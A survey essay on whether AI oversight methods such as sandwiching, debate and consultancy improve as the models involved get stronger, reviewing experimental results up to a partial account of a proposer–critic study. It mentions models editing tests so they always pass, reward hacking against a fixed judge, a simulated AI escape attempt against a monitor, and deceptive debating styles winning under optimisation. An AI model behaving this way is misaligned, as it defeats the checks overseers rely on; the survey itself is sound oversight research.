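# Do AI oversight methods improve as the models involved get stronger? The empirical evidence

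## What it means for oversight to improve with stronger models

AI developers shape a model's behaviour partly by having a person or another model rate its answers, summaries or code, then training it towards outputs that were rated well. Similar judging happens after training, whenever somebody has to decide whether to accept the model's work. The person or model that judges is the overseer, and the model whose work is judged is the overseen model.

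Some tasks hardly need a judge, because a computer can compare a number with the known solution, check a formal proof or run a program against tests. Even then, the check has to be right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that in slightly misconfigured programming exercises, models often edit the tests so that they always pass. Most work has no automatic check, and human judgement of it has known weaknesses. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a class of research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted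 without good evidence.

The volume of AI-written work is a separate difficulty for oversight. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company while the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%. The load on each reviewer doubled, and people looked less closely at the changes they still reviewed, increasingly approving them without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, so the extra load did no damage detectable by this measure.

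Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model accurately. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. It also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the main evidence comes from experiments.

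Several of these methods give the overseer a helper model, which might criticise an answer, explain it, or argue one side of a debate before a judge. Better models should make better helpers, which raises the hope that oversight could keep up with AI progress. But the overseen model also gets better, and its mistakes may become harder to spot.

### Experiments with known answers

To tell whether an overseer judged correctly, an experimenter has to know the correct answer, or ground truth. But the cases of real interest are those in which nobody knows it. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this problem that became known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from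 the experts, who only evaluate the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give advice that doctors would approve.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version tried at the AI company Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit on QuALITY kept them from reading the whole story. Participants could question a chat model freely, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

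| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model outscored both people alone and the model alone. The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants counted for each task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant in each group who had outscored the model unaided, and so was not a weaker overseer. They also revealed the answer after each question, feedback that real overseers would not have. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show whether a better model would help more.

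Later experiments mostly kept using questions with known answers, but replaced the human judges with models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges, which made it feasible to run about five million model calls. It also distinguished two ways to put a judge at a disadvantage: hiding a text that the helpers can read, or showing the judge everything but using a less capable model. Hiding a text is easy to control, but it creates a narrow kind of weakness. A helper can make up for it by quoting the right passage, which wouldn't help a judge who can't follow a proof.

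Model judges may also be poor substitutes for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most weaker models made no comparable gain. The comparison is imperfect because two of the model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, already scored about 85% before the debate when the researchers left their prior beliefs alone, so they had much less room to improve than people did. Still, a result from model judges needs to be tested on humans before anyone relies on it for humans.

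A more basic limit of sandwiching is that it requires someone better than the model. Cotra guessed that a method that had worked for people at several levels of ability would probably keep working once the model surpassed the best of them. No sandwiching experiment can test that extrapolation directly.

### Which model gets stronger

"Stronger models" can refer to the overseer, the helper, the overseen model or the model that scores the experiment. An experimenter can upgrade each of these separately, although one model sometimes has two roles. A debater, for example, helps the judge and also stands in for the capable system under supervision. The result often depends on the models' relative strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) found that a critic helped the judge only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.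 This suggests that upgrading only the judge could eliminate the benefit of a previously useful helper.

The scorer is usually an answer key, so it is easy to overlook. Where no key exists, another model may score the result. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation in which an AI tried to escape from a company while a monitor tried to stop it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated events and ruled on whether the escape had succeeded. A different narrator might have ruled differently even with the same AI and monitor.

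The result depends heavily on which side developers upgrade. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of the errors in a model's work, and the developers then upgrade the overseer, the model, or both.

| Share of errors caught (invented figures) | Old overseen model | Stronger overseen model |
|---|---|---|
| Old overseer | 80% | 65% |
| Stronger overseer | 90% | 75% |

A researcher who upgrades only the overseer sees a rise from 80% to 90% and can truthfully report that the method improves with stronger models. One who upgrades only the overseen model sees a fall from 80% to 65% and can just as truthfully report that the method breaks down. Upgrading both, which is closest to what happens as the whole field advances, lowers the result from 80% to 75%, because in this example the better overseer adds ten points whichever model it oversees and the better overseen model subtracts fifteen.

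Oversight can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through. If the old model made 100 errors in a thousand answers and the new one makes 60, the number missed falls from 20 to 15, even though the catch rate drops from 80% to 75%. Whether the outcome is better depends on how serious the missed errors are.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a model's outputs have been selected or trained to score well with a particular overseer. It can change how well oversight works even if neither the overseer nor the overseen model is upgraded. An overseer who catches 80% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer after the overseen model has had thousands of attempts to learn what gets through. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI-written research is trained for human approval, the training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

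Training a model against a judge tends to make the model both more capable and better at exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained the overseen model on mathematics problems against the verdicts of a frozen judge. The model started slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems and soon overtook it. If such a judge starts making more mistakes, the cause could be the wider capability gap, the model's growing skill at exploiting the judge, or both.

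### Measures of strength

Researchers can't measure a model's capability directly, so they use proxies. The oldest is parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. It works tolerably well within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, but it is misleading across families and years. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts and found that parameter count predicts factual knowledge about as well in new models as in old ones. It is a less consistent guide to reasoning, since a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. A larger overseer may therefore know more than a smaller one without being better at following an argument.

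Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, reflects the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, points out that parameter count alone is ambiguous, because the most efficient training increases data in step with parameters. Compute then grows roughly as the square of the parameter count, so the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. If the effort of keeping models safe grew as the parameter count to the power 1.5, it would grow faster than the parameter count but more slowly than compute.

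Benchmark scores, or results on standard tests, come closer to what models can do, but they only partly agree with each other. The research organisation Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into a single index. Its page on benchmark correlations gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, or 0.68 between tests from different categories, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order. Skill at a task also differs from skill at judging it, and in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) a high mathematics score did not guarantee good marking. Models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro marked real students' mathematical reasoning, and none gave the same mark as the experts more than 38% of the time, while human markers agreed with each other 82% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

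An Elo rating, which comes from chess, is a skill score fitted from wins and losses. If two players have ratings E1 and E2, the first player's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((E2 - E1)/400))

With a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so P = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Equal ratings give 50%. Only the difference between ratings matters, and it is meaningful only among players who have been rated together. A 400-point lead at pleasing users in a chat is little help in predicting the odds of catching a hidden flaw in code. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model a general rating, taken from a public leaderboard of user votes, and separate ratings for playing the overseer and the overseen model in each game. They expected game ratings to be flat at both ends of the general scale, because a very weak model can't play at all and a very strong one has no room to improve.

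None of these scales measures ability in equal steps. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score usually means a better model, but a ten-point gain at one place on a scale need not reflect the same improvement as a ten-point gain at another. This complicates any claim that overseers improve "faster" than the models they oversee.

Best-of-N adjusts strength without changing the model: the experimenter samples N outputs and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. If each sample independently has a 30% chance of being right and the scorer never errs, the chance of getting a right answer is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^N, which is 76% for four samples. Real scorers do err, so best-of-N also selects for wrong answers that the scorer rates highly. It is therefore both a proxy for strength and a source of optimisation pressure. When Bowman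 and colleagues took the best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning from their unchanged model, its accuracy on QuALITY rose from 59.2% to 66.9%, but its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

### What counts as improvement

Accuracy is the simplest measure, but a stronger overseer would be more accurate even without the method's help. Many experiments therefore also report the gain over the overseer working alone. In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU test, people scored 75.4% with help, a gain of 18.2 points. That closed about 55% of the 32.8-point gap between unaided people and the expert estimate. Studies of weak supervision use a similar fraction, called the performance gap recovered. Accuracy can rise while the gain shrinks. For example, if a stronger overseer scored 70% alone and 80% with the same help, accuracy would be higher than in the MMLU test, but the gain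 would be only ten points.

Resistance to exploitation has to be measured differently, with tests repeated as optimisation pressure builds. A method can do well in a single round of questions and still fail these tests. Kenton and colleagues compared the frozen judge's verdicts with the true answers throughout training. They counted a falling correlation between the two as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors. Confidence that rises more than accuracy is an early hint of trouble. Access to the model raised the MMLU participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy, and some of them accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

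Researchers have measured four relationships between model strength and oversight in some detail. In debate, they vary how persuasive the debaters are and record how often the judge picks the right answer. In weak supervision, they train models of different sizes on a weaker model's labels and compare the results with those from training on correct labels. In automated interpretability, where one model describes what a component inside another responds to, they vary the explaining model and score its descriptions. With reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and then score another model's outputs, they vary the reward model's size and track the outputs' true quality as they are optimised more strongly for its score.

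## Debate over a hidden text: judge accuracy as debaters become more persuasive

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, before a judge who knows less than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to win such debates, which should push them towards honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Better debaters should then help the judge by being better at exposing each other's false claims, but they should mislead the judge more often if lying is easier.

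Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent contributes anything. In consultancy, a single person or model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. The consultant is randomly assigned to defend the right or wrong answer, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, in which a model may learn to sound right to people who can't check its claims.

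### Early results with human debaters and GPT-4

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about the QuALITY stories (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Judges had 90 seconds with the story, the two arguments and the short passages the writers quoted in support. The quoted passages made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

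One possible explanation was that the writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Under a scoring rule that gave them little reason to abstain, judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the quoted passages and 72.2% when they also saw both rounds of argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, judges could look things up in the story, so the arguments could add less.

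Michael and colleagues gave the judge no access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from a university debating team, served as debaters and judges, and each debate continued in turns until the judge felt ready to decide. In other sessions, GPT-4 argued and people judged.

| Judge accuracy (%) | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 arguing | 78 | 80 |
| People arguing | 84 | 74 |

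Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people did the arguing, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debate showed no such gain with GPT-4, largely because GPT-4 argued badly. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and when it had to defend a wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Michael and colleagues read these results as a first sign of a trend, since accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy when the debaters were skilled than when they were weak. But the trend is based on two data points, and neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from the human ones.

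### Debaters of graded strength

Measuring how judge accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive required many debaters of different strength on the same task, and models that were able to debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear measurement. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the team had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed.

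They picked hard QuALITY questions: every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had. For each question they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A debate then ran as follows:

1. Two copies of a model read the whole story, and each received one of the two answers to defend. Their instructions were otherwise the same, so nothing told a debater whether its side was true.
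2. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant could write 300 words per round, which kept the maximum amount of argument equal.
3. A program compared every passage that a debater marked as a quotation with the story, and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.
4. The judge, who never saw the story, read the transcript and picked an answer. Model judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page, so they judged each transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

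The researchers made 20 debaters from four base models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters used best-of-N, in which the debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument and a scoring model that couldn't see the story picked the one it estimated was most likely to persuade a judge. Others used critique and refinement, in which a second model that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised its argument. Some combined the two. Neither technique requires anyone to know the correct answer.

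Debater strength is measured by persuasiveness, which is how often a judge picks a debater's side, averaged over debates in which it defends each of the two answers. This can be calculated without knowing which answer is correct. The researchers ran a tournament that matched debaters of similar standing on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and fitted Elo ratings to the win rates. They then used the answer key to give each debater separate ratings for defending true and false answers. Under the Elo formula, if a debater rated 200 points higher when defending true answers debated a copy of itself, the judge would pick the correct answer 76% of the time.

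Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and counted how often the judge was right, rather than relying on this prediction. The two sides were equally skilled in these debates, so a judge could not be right merely because the stronger debater happened to have the true answer.

### What happened to accuracy

In the main comparison, the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, and the human judges were 21 paid annotators.

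| Judge accuracy (%) | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. The same model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between its unaided score and its score with the text. The human scores for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements on 47 questions, but the unaided human score comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is less comparable.

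In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, judge accuracy rose with their rating. In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as N increased. Consultants won more often, but their win rate rose more when they defended wrong answers than when they defended right ones.

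Judge accuracy in debate also rose with debater persuasiveness when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, though these weaker judges were less accurate throughout and less able to tell stronger debaters from weaker ones. For example, when GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) debated GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32), the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the weaker debater 18% of the time and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge did so 30% of the time.

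The evidence of a trend is much weaker for human judges, because they saw only a few kinds of debater. In a smaller experiment with 519 judgements, people judged debates in which each of two lower-rated debaters argued against a copy of itself. The debater based on Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and the one based on GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60, compared with 141 for the debater in the main experiment. Accuracy was lower with both than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where it ranged from 86% to 92%. However, the two weaker debaters gave very similar results despite the 139-point difference in their ratings, so ratings based on model judges evidently predict only roughly how a debater will do with human judges.

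### Why an opponent could reverse the trend

Part of the contrast between debate and consultancy is arithmetic. Let c be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and w how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Since each case comes up half the time,

win rate = (c + w)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2

A consultant who always convinced the judge would have c = w = 1, and the judge would be right exactly half the time. So as consultants approach perfect persuasion, accuracy has to approach chance. In debate, accuracy can rise or fall as debaters become more skilled. When a debater faces a copy of itself, one side wins whenever the other loses, so the average win rate stays at 50% regardless of skill.

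The fall in accuracy under consultancy depends on how gullible the judge is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Given its accuracy of 54%, this implies that it accepted roughly 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A more sceptical judge might have held up better as the consultants improved. Michael's group later repeated the comparison with a judge trained to be better calibrated, and debate was still the only protocol in which stronger arguers significantly raised accuracy.

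A second reason is that an opponent can supply evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out. Khan and colleagues reviewed the cases that human judges got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges could ask for contrary passages, but if none came, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding them or none existed. The most common problem in the failed debates, present in 67% of them, was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Greater skill should make that mistake less common in debates, but it should also help a dishonest consultant hide evidence.

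Rebuttal seems to have mattered less. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weak judge became much less accurate as the debate continued. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up by Michael's group, trained debaters with reinforcement learning and compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant arguing for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. On easier questions, judge accuracy was 82.2% with double consultancy, 82.5% with debate and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 62.0%, 65.7% and 56.7%, respectively. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge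 hearing both sides, though debate added some further benefit on the harder questions.

### What made a debater persuasive

"More persuasive" here means winning more often before a particular kind of judge under particular rules, so it is easy to read too much into the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was both the main judge and the scoring model that picked the best arguments. When the researchers used GPT-4-Base for scoring instead, accuracy rose less clearly with debater strength. Model judges also favored long arguments, so the researchers set strict word limits, without which a debater could have raised its rating by writing more.

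The choice of base model predicted a debater's rating better than best-of-N or refinement did, so moving up the scale largely meant moving from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo is better at many things besides persuasion, including reading a long story and copying from it accurately. GPT-4-Turbo debaters invented fewer quotations, and within each model family the stronger debaters used more verified ones. The judge may have become more accurate because better readers found better evidence. The trend isn't only a difference between models, since best-of-N raised both persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy when the base model stayed the same. However, the best-of-N debaters also quoted more accurately.

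A further test supports the idea that much of the benefit of debate came from the evidence. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also gained from quoted passages but not from arguments.

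The result therefore depends heavily on the quotation checker. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and a judge who had never seen the text would have no way to find out. Trusted publications or experimental data might serve the same purpose in a dispute about a scientific claim, but there may be nothing a program can verify by matching words when the dispute is about whether a research plan is sound.

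In the main experiment, the judge was the same model as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions, with no hidden text and the less capable Claude 2 as judge. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy by less than earlier work had suggested.

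Another complication is that the debaters came from models trained to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when given a wrong answer to defend. Concessions are unlikely to have created the trend, since conceding loses the round and reveals the right answer to the judge, which lowers the debater's rating while raising accuracy. Honesty training may also have left the models worse at lying than their general ability would allow, which is harder to rule out. Models without that limitation might have a smaller advantage when defending the true answer, or none. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not suit deceptive models.

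Finally, the optimisation was mild. Nobody trained the debaters to win, and GPT-4-Turbo's gains in persuasiveness levelled off after 16 samples. The result therefore covers only a limited range of debating skill.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Some object that consultancy is too weak a baseline for debate, because in ordinary use nobody orders an AI model to defend a wrong answer half the time. They argue that researchers should compare debate with "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses its own answer and is trained to be convincing. If the truth is easier to defend on a given question, and the consultant can tell that it is, it will choose the truth even if its only goal is to convince the judge. In ordinary consultancy, the same consultant would have to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and would sometimes succeed.

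Michael and colleagues forced the choice for two reasons. It gives consultancy the same even starting odds as debate, and it shows how a judge copes with an unreliable adviser. If a consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by deferring to it, and the experiment would reveal little about the judge's ability to catch the other 10%. In an online discussion of the objection, Khan disputed the assumption that the truth is easier to defend when the judge hears only one side. Khan gave the example of the square root of 3. A non-expert who heard only a plausible argument that it is rational, or only one that it is irrational, could accept either, whereas a judge in a debate has to compare the two.

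The objection weakens the claim that debate beats consultancy by 10 or 20 points, because much of that margin may come from forcing the consultant to defend an assigned answer. It doesn't affect the finding that judges are more accurate with stronger debaters, since that finding involves no consultant. The finding that judges are less accurate with stronger consultants is more vulnerable, because a stronger consultant that could choose its answer might use its skill to defend the correct one.

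### Later tests of the trend

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same trend, but made debaters stronger by evolving their written instructions for how to argue rather than by changing the model. The experiment began with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each generation, the sets competed in debates over hidden QuALITY stories, the less persuasive half dropped out, and a model wrote variations on the survivors. After 20 generations, a set's Elo rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892).

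That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions. One of the seven styles was also deliberately inept, and selection kept its worst performers. Including very bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if rating and accuracy are only loosely related among the good ones. In a run with 100 questions, the rationality style led for most of the run, but the deception style overtook it in the last two generations. This is slight evidence that longer optimisation could favour less honest ways of winning. However, instructions selected for persuasiveness did at least as well on new questions as instructions selected for helping the judge find the correct answer, even though only the latter were selected using the answer key.

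*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims rather than fiction. Debate beat consultancy with all five kinds of judge, including people and model judges with assigned personas, and the highest accuracy was 78.5%. This is evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy extends to another kind of task, but the experiment compared protocols and judges, so it provides little evidence about what happens as debaters improve.

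Image experiments from 2026 varied optimisation pressure directly, in a setting without language. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of a picture's 36 squares. A consultant that saw the whole picture chose a label and then revealed the four squares that best supported it. In debate, an opponent chose half of the four squares and tried to undermine the label. The experimenters adjusted the pressure by having players choose at random from a list of their best moves. With a long list, the players moved almost at random, and with only one move on the list, they played as well as they could.

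With a fixed judge, more pressure made the consultant's label less accurate on all six versions of the image collections, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. In debate, accuracy at full pressure was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with random play. Having an opponent prevented most of the decline, but accuracy didn't clearly rise as it did for Khan and colleagues. The consultant chose its own label, so a forced choice can't explain the decline in consultancy.

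The experimenters then trained the judge on the kind of evidence each protocol produced. Accuracy under consultancy recovered, and on handwritten digits the chosen label was right about 94% of the time both with a consultant and in the best version of debate. In this setting, the opponent helped mainly because the fixed judge had weaknesses that a lone consultant could exploit. An opponent can show little that is new with four squares of a small picture, so debate may help more where the evidence is richer. But a human judge is more like the fixed classifier than the retrained one, because people can't relearn how to judge each time the models improve.

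## Debate when the judge sees the whole problem but is less able

People who supervise a very capable AI system may have the whole program, proof or research plan in front of them and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments should therefore include judges who reason less well or know less than the debaters, as well as judges who cannot see a text the debaters can. Michael and colleagues had called their own hidden-text study only a proxy for such supervision, and warned that debate might work differently on harder questions. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako wrote that debate's advantage had disappeared in experiments where the judge could see the whole problem, which they considered the more relevant case for AI models overseeing other AI models.

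When the judge sees the whole problem, debate also has to improve on a higher baseline. Khan and colleagues' unaided model judge did no better than guessing without the story, so almost any evidence helped. A judge with full access may do quite well alone, and debate can persuade that judge to abandon a correct answer.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY; a set of questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of the very hard science test GPQA in which only the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer. Five hid nothing: the ordinary version of GPQA, the MMLU exam questions, school mathematics problems, artificial logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The ninth combined questions with images,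 which the judge could also see.

Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds. Each wrote four versions of every argument, and Gemini picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions. Each question offered the right answer and a wrong one chosen at random, so the wrong answers were probably less tempting than those Khan and colleagues had selected.

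Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. When the text was hidden from them, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than alone. But every judge, even the weakest, did better reading the text itself than judging a debate about it. On the five tasks with no hidden text or images, debate compared much less favourably with the judge answering alone.

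| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They concluded that debate had a small benefit or none. The one positive result is weak evidence, since a p-value of 0.037 isn't very surprising among this many comparisons.

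The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the objection. A more skilful debater might not have helped much there, because the judge already had the right objection. The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA, and six of those errors came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour.

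Part of the problem may be that the judges had little practice. Developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that some training in judging debates would improve the results.

### Stronger debaters, slightly better judgements

The same team varied the debaters' strength by matching five debaters against each other: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. The debates had only opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results but divided the rating difference by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 400-point lead means an 86% chance of winning rather than 91%.

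Higher-rated debaters led to more accurate judgements on the tasks with a hidden text. On the tasks without one, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues described the overall effect as marginal. All five debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their rating. On hidden-text tasks it seemed to grow slightly, whereas Khan and colleagues had found a clear increase.

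The flat trend on tasks with no hidden text could mean that a debater's skill does little to help the correct answer win. It could also mean that the debaters had little influence on the judge, so good and bad ones had similar win rates. The narrow range of ratings fits the second explanation. So does the choice of judge, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater and needed their help least. However, the results were broadly similar when the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 judged the same contest.

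Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Best-of-N is an easy stand-in for training a model to win debates, so Kenton and colleagues called the result a mildly negative sign for that kind of training. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N had raised both the rating and the judge's accuracy. But the implementations differed in that Kenton and colleagues sampled only four arguments, compared with up to 32 in the earlier experiments, and had the debater's own model choose among them.

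The ratings may also partly reflect how much a debater resembles its judge. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its general ability, possibly because they favoured writing from their own family of models.

### When the model picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it chooses, and open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chooses and an opponent has to defend the other. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini chose the right answer 84% of the time.

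Judges in open consultancy tended to accept whatever the consultant chose, right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Overall, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both protocols on these tasks, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

A little arithmetic shows why overall accuracy can hide an improvement in catching errors. Suppose the overseen model is right with probability r. Compared with open consultancy, debate raises the judge's accuracy on wrong choices by y points and lowers it on right choices by x points. Overall accuracy improves only if

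(1 − r)y > rx

If r is 84%, y has to be more than 5.25 times x. If r is 95%, y has to be more than 19 times x. So as the overseen model gets more accurate, it becomes harder for any procedure that criticizes its answers to beat simple deference on overall accuracy, even if the procedure catches most of the remaining errors. For oversight, the error rate on the wrong answers is often more important, because those are the answers that need correcting.

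### A proposer and a critic

Elasky and two co-authors designed their 2026 experiments around this task of catching a model's own mistakes. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same solution but has no critic. Neither condition forces a model to defend something it thinks is false.

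The problems came from two sources with reliable answers. One was a set of 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions a computer can check with hidden tests. The other was the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

The score was macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. For one type of answer, say correct ones, F1 is

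F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

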